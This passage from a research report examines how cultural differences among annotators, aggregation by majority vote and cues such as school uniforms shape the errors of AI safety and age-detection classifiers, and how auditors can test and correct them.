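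Quechua users described both over- and under-blocking. Although 42 per cent reported a removal or restriction, some posted in Quechua instead of Spanish because platforms often did not moderate it. Many of the removed posts may therefore have been in Spanish, but the survey does not separate them by language. Users of other languages changed letters, replaced words with emojis or added unrelated material to get past the filters, and people who post real abuse can use the same tricks.

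## Whose judgement the labels record

Most of the classifiers described so far learned from examples that people had labelled. If those people interpret a uniform or a phrase as people usually do where they live, the classifier learns to do the same. Ordinary tests do not reveal this, because developers usually compare the classifier's results with labels from people who interpret these cues the same way.

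### How opinions become "ground truth"

Annotators label text by following a guideline, and some guidelines leave more to personal judgement than others. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *D3CODE*, asked people to rate how offensive online comments were, but gave only half of the raters a definition. It defined extremely offensive language as rude or vulgar words used to insult a person or group. The other half relied on their own idea of offensiveness.

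The developer then has to turn the answers into one label, and the method affects the result. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked raters at least 16 detailed questions about the safety of each chatbot conversation, and counted a rater's verdict as "unsafe" if any answer was "yes". Requiring two "yes" answers would have produced fewer unsafe verdicts from the same answers.

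Developers usually combine several people's verdicts by majority vote. They often call the result "ground truth" and use it to train and test the classifier. *Harm or Humor* (2026), a collection of jokes, memes and videos, used seven annotators from the Middle East, North Africa and North America. It settled each label by majority vote without discussion, so a four-to-three vote would produce the same label as a unanimous one.

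### Seven annotators against three

Suppose a developer hires ten annotators to label pictures for a classifier that detects minors. Seven come from a country where only schoolchildren wear a white blouse and a dark skirt, and three from a country where university students wear them too. When shown a picture of a student dressed this way, the seven choose "minor" and the three choose "adult", so the label is "minor" by majority vote.

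The same ten people also label 1,000 test pictures. Of these, 100 show a person in this uniform, and 90 of those people are adult students. The labellers mark all 100 as "minor". Suppose the labels of the other 900 pictures match the true ages, and that any reasonable model gets 95 per cent of these right. The table compares a model that treats everyone in the uniform as a minor with one that can tell adult students from pupils.

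| | Agreement with the labels | Agreement with true ages |
|---|---|---|
| Treats everyone in uniform as a minor | 95.5% | 86.5% |
| Can tell students from pupils | 86.5% | 95.5% |

The developer sees only the first column and would choose the worse model.

Hiring more annotators from the same pool would make the labels more consistent but not more accurate. If 70 per cent of the pool associate the uniform with school, a random panel of three, deciding by majority vote, would label an adult student as a minor 78 per cent of the time, and a panel of 25 would do so 98 per cent of the time. Similarly, the near-perfect agreement between the two researchers who labelled the Children in the Wild pictures does not show that their labels are accurate.

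### Four studies that kept the disagreement

Some researchers publish every annotator's judgement, along with facts about the annotators. Besides the collections by Davani and Aroyo, there are two more large ones. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2023) compares English-speaking countries, and *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) studies generated images. The table counts only annotators whose answers the researchers kept.

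| Study | Material | Annotators | Where they lived | Judgements per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroyo and colleagues, larger set | 990 chatbot conversations | 160 | India, United States | 60–70 |
| Aroyo and colleagues, smaller set | 350 chatbot conversations | 104 | United States | 104 |
| Davani and colleagues | 4,554 online comments | 4,309 | 21 countries | at least 24 |
| Lee and colleagues | 1,580 online posts | 1,061 | Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa, United States | 25 |
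| Rastogi and colleagues | 1,000 generated images with their prompts | 637 | Britain, United States | about 32 |

Lee and colleagues asked five people in each of five countries whether a post was hate speech and took the majority vote for each country. All five countries agreed on only 56.2 per cent of the posts. Pairs of countries agreed on 78.8 per cent on average, ranging from 74.0 per cent for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7 per cent for Australia and Britain.

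Some of this disagreement is unrelated to country, because any two panels of five people will sometimes disagree. To allow for that, Lee and colleagues repeatedly drew two random panels from the 25 annotators of each post. These mixed panels agreed on about 81 per cent of the posts, so splitting people by country lowered agreement by only about two percentage points on average, and by seven for Singapore and South Africa. The true effect of country is probably somewhat larger, since two panels from the same country would presumably agree more often than two mixed ones.

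Lee and colleagues also looked for the reasons people disagreed about 400 of the 692 disputed posts. The most common reason was sarcasm, followed by personal bias on divisive topics. In some cases, people may not have known a word. One post contained an Australian slur for Aboriginal people, and the majority called it hate speech in Australia, Britain and South Africa but not in Singapore or the United States.

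A model can match some countries' labels better than others. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, matched 80.6 per cent of the American labels and 74.7 per cent of the Singaporean ones. Naming Singapore in the question did not help. On posts where all five annotators in a country agreed, GPT-4 matched 95 per cent of the American labels and 87 per cent of the Singaporean ones, so greater disagreement among Singaporeans does not fully explain the gap.

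Davani and colleagues covered many more countries and grouped them into eight regions. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement among people from the same region ranged from 0.09 to 0.14, and their agreement with people from other regions ranged from 0.09 to 0.11. Sub-Saharan Africa had the largest gap, 0.14 against 0.10, while the region that includes China had no gap. Agreement was low everywhere partly because the researchers chose half of the comments because earlier annotators had disagreed about them.

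Davani and colleagues also sorted the participants into six groups based on their answers to a questionnaire about moral values such as care, authority and purity. One group was more cohesive than any region, with agreement of 0.18 among its members and 0.12 with everyone else. Members of another group agreed less with each other (0.07) than with outsiders (0.10). Shared values therefore sometimes matter more than a shared region.

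Annotators from different regions disagreed most about comments that mentioned a group, such as Muslims, Christians or transgender people. One comment complained about transgender athletes and students. Most annotators in the Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania found it offensive, and most in the other four regions did not. Those who found it offensive may have had opposite reasons, with some objecting to hostility towards transgender people and others to any mention of them. The label doesn't include the reason, so a model trained on it can't distinguish between the two.

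### Differences within one country

Annotators can also differ by profession. For the smaller set of conversations, Aroyo and colleagues compared the crowd's majority vote with a safety expert's label. The expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" in 30 per cent of cases, and the reverse happened in 4 per cent. The total disagreement of 34 per cent is higher than the average between two countries in Lee and colleagues' study, though the two studies used different material and questions.

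Experts are not always stricter than other raters. Rastogi and colleagues compared a varied group of annotators with raters trained in safety policy and with two automatic classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma. The trained raters and both classifiers missed many images that the varied group considered harmful because of bias, such as stereotypes. An earlier, similar study, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), found this too, but also found violent images that experts flagged and the varied group did not.

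Rastogi and colleagues recruited similar numbers of people from 30 combinations of sex, age group and ethnicity, and asked how harmful each image was to them personally. They estimated how likely a random member of one group was to give a higher score than a random member of another, where 0.5 means no difference. The estimate was 0.57 for Black raters compared with white raters, 0.55 for women compared with men, and 0.503 for the youngest compared with the oldest. The gaps shrank when people judged how harmful others would find the image.

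Small average differences can still change some labels. The researchers simulated panels of five and counted the images that one group would probably flag and everyone else would pass. Of the 450 images they had chosen for possible bias, South Asian, Latino and Black panels each flagged between 24 and 28 that the others passed.

These results cover ethnicity, age and sex among people in Britain and the United States, and cannot be used to predict what people in Seoul or Cairo would flag. The ethnic groups are also broad: the "East Asian" group included people who had described themselves as Middle Eastern, and the "South Asian" group included South-East Asians. If an Egyptian and a Korean rater read a headscarf differently, the results would not show it, because both would be in the "East Asian" group.

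### How much of this is culture

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, analysed these four collections together with four others. They searched 1,062 records and found only eight datasets that reported both the demographics of the annotators and where they came from. They sorted countries into cultural zones based on the World Values Survey, an international poll about values, and modelled each rating as

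rating = average + rater's tendency + item's severity + remainder.

The second term captures how strict each rater is in general. The rater's cultural zone explained about 5 per cent of the variation in strictness between raters. Age, sex and, where available, ethnicity together also explained about 5 per cent. In six of the eight datasets, adding the zone improved the predictions of a model that already included demographics. Most of the variation in strictness was still unexplained by either zone or demographics.

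The 5 per cent figure can understate the effect of culture because it measures only whether people from one zone are stricter overall. If they were stricter about clothing but more relaxed about swearing, the two differences could cancel out and the zone would seem to have no effect. Saakyan and colleagues therefore also looked at single items. They estimate that about 10 per cent are culturally sensitive, meaning that annotation that ignores culture would probably label them safe although people with a particular set of values consider them unsafe.

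Culture is therefore a poor predictor of an individual annotator's choices, but it is useful for deciding whom to recruit and which items to review again. The available categories are crude, however. One zone contains both Guatemala and the Philippines, and in one of the datasets 97 per cent of the raters came from a single zone.

People from the same country also disagree. For *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a test of safety risks specific to South Korea, three Korean researchers who had not helped build it checked 110 examples. Of the qualities they rated, they disagreed most about harmfulness. A test that used only one Korean annotator would have recorded that person's opinion as the country's.

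### Tests of gestures and dress

In the United States, people cross their fingers to wish for luck, but in parts of Vietnam the gesture can offend people, especially women. In *Mind the Gesture*, Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) collected judgements of 288 combinations of gesture and country, covering 25 gestures and 85 countries. Five people from the country's part of the world, but not necessarily from the country itself, judged each combination. A label for Vietnam may therefore come partly from people elsewhere in South-East Asia.

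The researchers deliberately avoided majority voting. They counted a gesture as offensive if at least three of the five annotators considered it rude or worse, or if even one considered it hateful. The second criterion protects small groups, because only one annotator may know that a gesture targets them. It also gives more weight to mistakes. If each annotator had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly choosing "hateful", 23 per cent of harmless gestures would count as offensive.

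By these labels, GPT-4o detected 87 per cent of the offensive gestures but also flagged 58 per cent of the inoffensive ones. The image generator DALL-E 3 refused only 10.7 per cent of requests for offensive gestures. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may do better. Yerukola and colleagues did require a majority verdict in their later test of social customs, and this excluded the most disputed ones.

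*CuRSE-Bench* (Jang, Son and colleagues, 2026) contains 10,709 descriptions of scenes that look ordinary in most places but have a harmful meaning in one region. The scenes include insulting gestures, political symbols and dress codes, such as those of the German far right. Native speakers from each region confirmed that the scenes were harmful there. A language model then scored each scene from 0 to 10, once without cultural information and once in the role of an expert on the region.

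The average score was 6.92 without the cultural information and 7.74 with it. On 2,648 ordinary harmful requests, the two versions gave almost the same scores, so the expert role did not simply make the model stricter. When Jang and colleagues gave the East Asian "expert" background knowledge about Europe, it did worse on East Asian scenes (an average of 7.16) than with no background knowledge (7.45) or the correct knowledge (7.67).

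A language model produced these scores, so they do not show how people from the six regions would score the scenes. The researchers also removed scenes whose meaning was disputed, and none of the regions covers sub-Saharan Africa.

Dress is harder to test because a garment usually appears with a setting. *MiSCHiEF* (2026) therefore generates some pictures of the garment in its country and others of it in neutral surroundings. A model that does well only on the first kind may be relying on the buildings in the background. However, both kinds show the garment as the generator renders it, which may be wrong.

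### Disagreement about facts and about norms

When two annotators disagree about a woman's age, at least one of them is wrong about a fact that her birth certificate would settle. They may also disagree about whether her clothes are indecent, which no document can settle.

Many annotators can make the same factual mistake. In Goff and colleagues' experiments on adultification, for example, people more often overestimated the ages of Black children.

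Averaging removes errors only if they point in different directions. Suppose ten annotators estimate the age of a 20-year-old woman. Seven who rarely see faces like hers each estimate 17, and three who often do each estimate 20. The average is 17.9, so she counts as a minor. Fixing such a label requires checking it against recorded ages or giving more weight to annotators whose earlier estimates were accurate for similar faces, and a vote does neither.

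The distinction is less clear when a rule is about apparent age, which depends on the observer. If the rule means how old she looks to an ordinary person in the country where the picture was taken, the three annotators' estimates may be better.

Some disputes that seem to be about norms are also about facts. The American who passed the post containing a slur for Aboriginal people might have called it hateful after learning what the word meant. Sap and colleagues' annotators found tweets less offensive when they knew which dialect the tweets were in. Better information can resolve these disputes, but two people who both understand a ceremonial dance may still disagree about whether children should see it.

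### One standard or several

Rastogi and colleagues argue for "pluralistic alignment", which means building systems that can account for diverse and sometimes conflicting values. On this view, disagreement is information that a majority vote throws away. A single label isn't culturally neutral either, since it reflects the majority's views. When annotators split seven to three along regional lines, a developer who keeps a record of the split can at least see that the image needs attention.

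Not all disagreement among raters is meaningful, so a model trained to reproduce all of it would also reproduce mistakes. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of the 123 raters in their smaller set, for reasons such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. They acknowledge that sincere differences are still hard to separate from mistakes and badly worded questions.

A more basic objection is that some rules exist to protect people whatever those around them think. The United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child, which nearly every country has ratified, defines a child as anyone under 18, unless the law that applies to the child sets an earlier age of majority. If annotators in some region considered sexual pictures of 16-year-olds acceptable, that would not justify permitting them there. A global service also cannot easily apply a weaker rule in one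 country, because a picture uploaded there can reach users everywhere.

A filter that follows local standards can also enforce local prejudice. If most annotators in a country find a photograph of two men holding hands indecent, a filter trained on their labels would remove it, and gay people there would be the first harmed. Davani and colleagues warn against using their data this way, writing that a group's tendency to find more or less content offensive does not necessarily mean that moderation rules should differ for that group.

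Dividing the labels by country would not solve the problem, because each country has its own majorities and minorities. Davani and colleagues did not analyse caste, which matters in only some of the regions they studied, and did not ask about sexual orientation because the information is sensitive. A majority label from their Indian data could therefore hide disagreement between castes.

The case for a single standard is convincing for the age limit, but it does not justify using annotators from a single place. Even if everyone accepts that sexual pictures of minors are forbidden, the seven annotators would still mistake the Thai student for a schoolgirl. Applying one limit fairly requires people who know what a uniform means where the picture comes from.

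For clothing, gestures and manners, there is more reason to let standards vary. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a safety test for several countries and languages, lists safety hazards such as self-harm and crime separately from breaches of cultural appropriateness, such as the wrong form of address or badly placed chopsticks. A service could apply the first list everywhere and adapt the second to each place. A picture of bare breasts at a ceremony would be harder to assign to either list, because some people see sexual content and others see traditional dress. Annotators can show how many people object to the picture, but the service still has to decide whether their objection justifies removing it.

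## How to find out which cue a classifier uses

A developer who knows what a uniform means in every country still has to find out whether a classifier relies on it. An auditor can compare error rates between groups, make heat maps, prompt the model to explain its output, or edit the input. Editing gives the strongest evidence because only editing changes the cue while leaving everything else the same.

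### Error rates by group

For this comparison, the auditor runs the classifier on cases with known answers, sorts them by group and calculates two rates for each group a. In the notation of *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024), these are

FPR(a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a)

FNR(a) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = a)

where A is the person's group, Y is 1 if the rule covers the case, and Ŷ is 1 if the classifier flags it. FPR is the false positive rate, and FNR, the false negative rate, is 1 minus recall. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) summarises each rate by the gap between the highest and the lowest group.

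The gap between the highest and lowest measured false positive rates tends to grow with the number of groups, even if the classifier treats everyone alike. If the true rate is 5 per cent in each of ten groups and the auditor has 100 permitted pictures from each, chance alone will typically produce a gap of six or seven percentage points.

A large and reliable gap between groups shows that the classifier works worse for some people, but not why. If a filter for minors flags 20 per cent of 20-year-old Thai women and 5 per cent of German women of the same age, the cause could be uniforms, faces, height or the quality of the photographs. Comparing Thai women with and without uniforms helps only a little, because the women in uniform are mostly students and probably appear in classrooms more often, so the cue could be the classroom instead of the uniform.

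### When the group label is a guess

Auditors rarely know the ethnicity or religion of the people in a set of photographs, so annotators have to guess. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes that race labels taken from pictures record how the annotator perceives a person. *One Label, One Billion Faces* (2021) says that this perception depends on the annotator's own background, and that categories with the same name may contain different faces in different datasets. Two audits that both report results for "South Asian" faces may therefore cover different populations.

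Wrong guesses about which group people belong to often make a gap between groups look smaller. Suppose two groups are the same size, and a filter wrongly flags 20 per cent of adults in the first and 5 per cent in the second. If the auditor guesses wrong for one in five people in each group, the filter flags 17 per cent of those labelled as the first group and 8 per cent of those labelled as the second. The auditor then measures a gap of 9 points instead of 15. *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes* (2022) proves that the measurement error in such cases is proportional to the true gap and to the error rates of the guesses. The proof assumes that, within each true group, wrong guesses are unrelated to the classifier's output.

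Some auditors use probabilities instead of a single guess. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes a system that counts each person fractionally in every group, in proportion to their estimated chance of belonging to it. Probabilities preserve information that a single guess discards, but simple fractional counting can shrink the measured gap even more because it mixes the two groups a second time. In the example, where each person has an 80 per cent chance of belonging to one group and a 20 per cent chance of belonging to the other, fractional counting gives false positive rates of 15.2 and 9.8 per cent, a gap of only 5.4 points. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) cites evidence that a proxy method can systematically under-report disparities.

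Guesses about who belongs to a group can also exaggerate a gap, as *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) shows with examples from lending. This happens when the guess and the outcome depend on the same thing. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 20 per cent of women in headscarves and 5 per cent of other women, whatever their religion. If half of the Muslim women in the test wear a headscarf and no other women do, the true rates are 12.5 per cent for Muslim women and 5 per cent for the rest. An annotator who labels only the women in headscarves as Muslim would measure 20 and 5 per cent, a gap of 15 points instead of 7.5.

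### Why the error rates cannot all be equal

Error rates can differ between groups even when a classifier's scores are calibrated, meaning that they match real frequencies. For example, 90 per cent of the people with a score of 90 per cent are minors. Suppose a filter gives everyone a score of either 90 or 10 per cent, flags everyone with the high score, and is calibrated in two countries, D and E. Of 1,000 people pictured in each country, 500 are minors in D and 180 in E. The scores can match these totals only if 500 people in D and 100 in E get the high score.

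| | Country D | Country E |
|---|---|---|
| Minors, of 1,000 people | 500 | 180 |
| Minors flagged | 450 | 90 |
| Adults flagged | 50 | 10 |
| Precision | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 1.2% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 50% |

The definitions of the rates force this result. If p is the share of people who are minors, then

FPR = (1 − FNR) × (1 − precision) / precision × p / (1 − p).

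The last factor is 1 in D and 0.22 in E. If precision and the false negative rate were the same in both countries, the false positive rate would have to be more than four times as high in D as in E. All three rates can match only if the countries have the same share of minors or the filter makes no false alarms.

A developer could instead aim for error rates of 10 per cent in both countries. In E, the filter would then flag 162 minors and 82 adults, so its precision would be 66 per cent. A flag would be much weaker evidence in E than in D, and the filter's scores would no longer be calibrated in both countries.

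An auditor therefore cannot conclude that a cue fails in a country just because the miss rate is higher there. Good calibration does not show that the cue works, either. A filter that gave every person in E a score of 18 per cent would be perfectly calibrated there without using the picture.

### Heat maps

In the 2024 audit, heat maps linked one filter's errors to women's faces. Grad-CAM, a common way to make such maps, calculates how much a small change in each of the network's internal pattern detectors would change the score. It then highlights the parts of the picture where the most influential detectors are active.

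A saliency map shows which part of an image influenced the filter, but not which cue in that part it used. If the map highlights the chest of a person in uniform, the filter may have reacted to the badge, the collar or the outline of the body. Other cues are not confined to one part of the image. For example, a filter that associates poor cameras or a certain colour of light with one country could use information from the whole picture.

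Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested explanation methods, including heat maps, on models with known faults. They added artificial signals to training pictures and confirmed that the models trained on them relied on those signals. The methods did not work well for users who did not already know what signal to look for, especially when it was something like a blurred background. Heat maps could also make a model appear to rely on a signal that it did not use. An auditor who already suspects that a classifier relies on uniforms may therefore find apparent support in a heat map even if the classifier does not use them.

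Many newer models are harder to interpret because they use transformers, networks that cut a picture into patches and calculate how much each patch should draw on the others. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) reviews adaptations of Grad-CAM and finds that some produce maps of which patches contribute to the score, while others map how the patches connect to the part of the network that produces the classification. If a model also processes text, the map depends on the words too, so "a child" may produce a different map from "a person in uniform". Researchers often don't fully report which method and wording they chose.

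*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends treating maps of a transformer's internal connections as illustrations rather than measurements, partly because a few outlying patches can dominate them. Its own method makes a simple kind of edit by removing patches, then measures how the output changes.

### Asking the model

A traditional image classifier returns only a score, but an auditor can ask a vision-language model why it flagged a picture. The answer is easy to understand and can suggest cues to test, but it does not show which cue the model used.

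An experiment with jewellery illustrates the problem. For *Does the Outfit Change the Price?*, Lee (2026) photographed a necklace that cost $2.43 in four ways: with formal clothes in front of a wood-panelled wall, at a party, with casual clothes in a recycling yard, and lying flat with nobody in the picture. Four models gave enough price estimates to compare, and all four priced the necklace at 1.9 to 3.3 times as much in the formal photograph as in the flat one.

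When Lee asked the models which visual cues they had used, they mentioned clothing or setting in 72 to 98 per cent of their answers. Grok 4.5 did so in 80 per cent, although its prices for the formal and the yard photographs did not differ significantly. Lee counted mentions with a keyword search that included words such as "background" and "lighting", and it also found matches in 40 to 90 per cent of the answers about the necklace lying flat. The models may have mentioned clothing or setting because people often do when they explain a price.

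Lee later asked three models whether a different outfit would have changed their estimate. Claude Fable 5 answered yes in all 24 conversations, GPT-5.6 in 43 of 62 and GPT-4o in 34 of 192. By then Lee had revealed the true price and told the models that the necklace was the same in every picture, so the question was leading. GPT-4o had also refused to price most of the photographs.

Telling a model to ignore a cue does not reliably stop it from using that cue. When Lee told the models to disregard clothing and setting, Claude's formal price fell from 3.3 to 2.6 times its yard price, and the other three models showed no reliable change. A safety model could likewise be told not to judge age by clothes, repeat that rule in its explanations, and still let a uniform affect its estimate of age.

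Lee also replaced the photographs with written descriptions. All six models in this part of the study gave formal settings prices 2.2 to 3.9 times as high as the yard's. The association between formal clothes and high prices therefore does not depend on how the models process images. An auditor could describe a uniform in words to a vision-language model to see whether it also associates the description with children.

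These results come from one necklace and one wearer, with only five to ten usable estimates for each model and photograph. The four photographs also differed in background, lighting and pose, so the gap in price estimates, like the models' explanations, does not establish that clothing was the cause. Lee proposes a follow-up that changes only the clothes.

### Counterfactual edits

After making counterfactual edits to a set of pictures, an auditor can calculate the mean shift in the verdict:

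mean shift = (1/n) × Σ [v(x′ᵢ) − v(xᵢ)]

where xᵢ is an original picture, x′ᵢ the edited version, n the number of pairs, and v is 1 if the classifier flags the picture and 0 if it does not. The same formula works with scores in place of verdicts. If putting 100 people in uniform makes a filter flag ten whom it had passed and pass ten whom it had flagged, the mean shift is zero. The auditor should therefore also report the share of verdicts that changed, here 20 per cent.

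In *StylisticBias*, Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) used this approach on a large scale, though for social judgements and not safety verdicts. They generated 500 photorealistic faces of adults and used an image editor to make about 50 versions of each, changing one feature at a time. This produced about 25,000 pictures, of which they tested 15,726. For each person, six open vision-language models chose between two descriptions, such as "wealthy" or "poor", from each of 25 pairs. Each model answered every question 12 times, with the options in different orders. The shift is the change in how often a model chose the more favourable description.

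Of the 34 features in the final test, about 15 accounted for nearly 80 per cent of the total shift, and fashion style had the largest effect. Any 15 would have accounted for 44 per cent if all had mattered equally, so the effect was less concentrated than the 80 per cent figure suggests. The effect also depended on the question. On average, the edits moved the choice between "stylish" and "unstylish" by 24 percentage points and between "wealthy" and "poor" by 11, but hardly affected judgements of honesty.

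Averages across groups hid some effects that ran in opposite directions. Multiple piercings lowered the share of favourable choices by 2.3 points for men and raised it by 1.1 points for women. Streetwear lowered it by 6.7 points for young adults and raised it by 1.7 points for elderly people. An overall average could also hide such a difference in a safety filter, for example if a uniform made the filter more likely to flag adults from one country and less likely to flag those from another.

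Some of the fashion effect may come from framing. The original pictures show only the head and shoulders, while those with new clothes show the whole body. Comparing two full-body pictures avoids this problem. For young adults, business clothes raised the favourable share by 8.5 points compared with the original portrait, and streetwear lowered it by 6.7. Framing cannot easily explain the 15-point difference between the two outfits.

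The study leaves out much of what matters for a safety filter. All the people in its pictures look like adults. Kolli and colleagues made pictures with headscarves but did not include them in the final test, and they dropped "provocative" clothing partly because the image generator often refused to produce it. The features that mattered were fairly consistent across the six models, though the size of the effects varied. An auditor might therefore use open models to find likely cues before testing a closed filter, but would still have to confirm that the filter uses them.

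Editing tools can introduce errors. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025) shows that asking a tool to change someone's smile, eyes or hair often changes the clothes or background too, according to stereotypes in the tool's training data. If a tool puts a woman in a school uniform and also makes her face rounder, the classifier may react to the face instead of the uniform.

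Researchers have tried to limit such side effects. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) starts from real photographs and instructs the editor to change only the face and keep the clothes, pose, background and approximate age. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) describes edits of people's apparent sex. With expert help, the researchers chose nine facial features for these edits, including the jawline, hairline and facial hair, and they filtered the results to 1,352 pairs of pictures. The equivalent for a uniform would be a list of its defining features, such as the badge, collar and skirt length, approved by people who know the garment.

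### The missing experiment

No published audit appears to vary dress and setting on a deployed system for detecting minors. Kireev and colleagues tested a commercial tool on pictures from the web, where faces, clothes and settings varied together. *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations* (2026) comes closer but covers only faces. It found that small changes in appearance altered age models' results more often for women and for some ethnic groups. *Facial Age Estimation* (2025) notes that clothing can cause errors in age estimates, and that methods for testing age estimators are less developed than those for testing identity verification systems.

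An audit of dress would not need an image generator, because real people can change their clothes. Researchers could recruit 80 adults aged 18 to 25 and 80 children aged 12 to 17 in each of four countries, for example Thailand, Britain, Egypt and Guatemala. All participants would have reliable records of their age, and children would take part only if they and their parents agreed. Every picture would be an ordinary portrait of a fully clothed person, with the same pose, distance and lighting. Each person would wear five outfits:

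- a plain shirt and trousers, for comparison
- a local school uniform
- a local university or work uniform
- a school uniform from one of the other countries
- local traditional or religious dress that the person is willing to wear

The foreign uniform helps separate the effect of the garment from the effect of the face. If a filter reacts to Thai adults in an English blazer but not to the same adults in a Thai school uniform, it may not recognise the Thai uniform. Photographing each outfit against a plain wall, in a classroom and in a street would give 15 pictures per person, or 9,600 in total.

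A rare change in the verdict is easy to miss in a study with few people. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 5 per cent of adults when they wear plain clothes and 15 per cent when they wear a uniform, including everyone it flagged in plain clothes. A study that photographed each adult both ways would need about 80 adults for an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result. A study that compared one group in uniform with another in plain clothes would need about 280 people in total.

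The researchers would record the filter's version and its verdict and score for each picture. They should also photograph everyone twice in the plain outfit. Age estimates for the same person vary from day to day, so only shifts larger than this variation would be evidence of a cue.

People from each country would view the outfit with the wearer's face hidden, confirm that it was accurate, and estimate how many of 100 local people dressed that way would be minors. Their estimates could be wrong, so the researchers should compare them with school rules and counts of what people wear.

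These local figures are necessary because a filter for minors is meant to use evidence of age, so a shift is not always a mistake. If the scores are probabilities, the weight that the filter gives to the uniform is

weight = [s₁ / (1 − s₁)] / [s₀ / (1 − s₀)]

where s₁ is the score in uniform and s₀ the score in plain clothes. If a uniform raises an adult's score from 20 to 80 per cent, its weight is 16. In country B of the earlier example, where many adults wear uniforms, the correct weight would be less than 3. For a filter against nudity or violence, by contrast, a school uniform should have a weight of 1, meaning that it makes no difference.

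The table gives some possible results for the filter for minors.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| School uniforms have the same weight everywhere, but local figures differ | the filter applies one association to every country |
| Only the English uniform raises scores | the filter does not recognise the other uniforms |
| A classroom raises scores even when people wear plain clothes | the filter uses the setting |
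| Uniforms raise scores only in classrooms | the filter uses the combination |
| Children in work clothes get much lower scores | clothing can cause the filter to miss minors |

The researchers should report results for adults and children separately, since a higher score means more over-blocking of adults but less under-blocking of children. Participants could state their own nationality and ethnicity, so that nobody has to guess them from photographs.

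### What makes such an audit difficult

Outsiders usually cannot get the scores. If a service flags everyone who scores above 50 per cent, clothes that raise a person's score from 15 to 45 per cent don't change the verdict, but the same clothes could push someone who looks slightly younger over the threshold. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that AI developers typically describe their safety mechanisms only in general terms. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* adds that outside researchers cannot validate the results of companies' internal safety tests.

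Researchers would also need the company's agreement before uploading pictures of children to a live service, because a false alarm could lead to an account ban or a report to the authorities. A private test system that returned scores and sent no reports would solve both problems. But the company would control access to that system, so researchers would need the right to publish unfavourable results.

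The experiment would also not show how clothing affects the detection of actual abuse material. Kale and colleagues explain that no standard test collections exist because the public cannot legally access such material and developers can do so only in limited cases. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) finds no working legal route in England and Wales or the United States for outside researchers to test whether AI systems can generate abuse material. Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows the government to authorise such tests, but the scheme was not yet operating in November 2026. In the United States, Stanford researchers have asked Congress to protect companies that test their own generators, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*.

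Mai and colleagues therefore list whether results from lawful substitutes apply to real abuse material as an open problem. Clothing might matter less in real material, for instance because many of the pictures show little of it, while the setting might matter more. Reporting hotlines and the police, who can lawfully hold such material, could run a detector on what they already have and publish its recall by dress, setting and age, without creating or releasing any pictures. Because this would compare error rates without controlled edits, it could show where the detector misses children but not which cue is responsible.

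## What can be changed, and what each change costs

A service whose filter misjudges Thai students can collect different training data, train the model to rely less on clothes, move the threshold, rewrite the rule, or send doubtful cases to a human reviewer. Recent tests cover some of these remedies much better than others, and each remedy still leaves some people misjudged.

### Local examples and local annotators

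Local labels produced a large gain in Taiwan. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) further trained Meta's Llama Guard 3 on prompts from Taiwanese chat logs and a popular forum, along with unsafe variants written by a language model. They tested it on 665 other prompts. The counts below are calculated from their published rates.

| | Unsafe prompts missed, of 133 | Harmless prompts flagged, of 532 |
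|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 58 | 14 |
| After training on 1,078 Taiwanese prompts | 3 | 9 |
| After training on 16,267 Taiwanese prompts | 8 | 1 |

About 69 per cent of the unsafe prompts that Llama Guard missed used a mock-question format from Taiwanese forums, in which an insult is phrased as a casual enquiry. Training on more Mandarin data from elsewhere did not solve the problem. Qwen3Guard had trained on roughly 107,000 Mandarin prompts, but its strict mode wrongly flagged 21 harmless prompts, 18 of them about politics. One was a request for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president.

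The test prompts came from the same pool as the training prompts and were labelled by the same criteria, so part of the gain may reflect how well the model learned these annotators' views. The model's score on an outside test of chat messages also rose, so the local training did no visible harm elsewhere.

This remedy requires human labour. For the Taiwanese collection, people labelled about 2,900 real prompts and checked about 2,600 generated ones. A telecom company can pay for that work, but many researchers cannot. In *Think Outside the Data* (2025), people who work on low-resource languages describe relying on volunteers and labelling only part of their data because funding runs out.

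The remaining errors fall on minorities within the region, whom the local majority can outvote. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) tested three later corrections on a hate speech classifier trained on majority labels. None restored its accuracy on posts that annotators had disagreed about, so the paper calls for a more representative group of annotators.

### Training a model to rely less on a cue

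A developer who already knows that uniforms mislead a filter can show it each person twice, in uniform and in other clothes, and penalise it for scoring the two pictures differently. In a simple form, training minimises

loss = classification error + λ × |s(x) − s(x′)|

where s is the score, x the original picture, x′ the edited one and λ the weight of the penalty.

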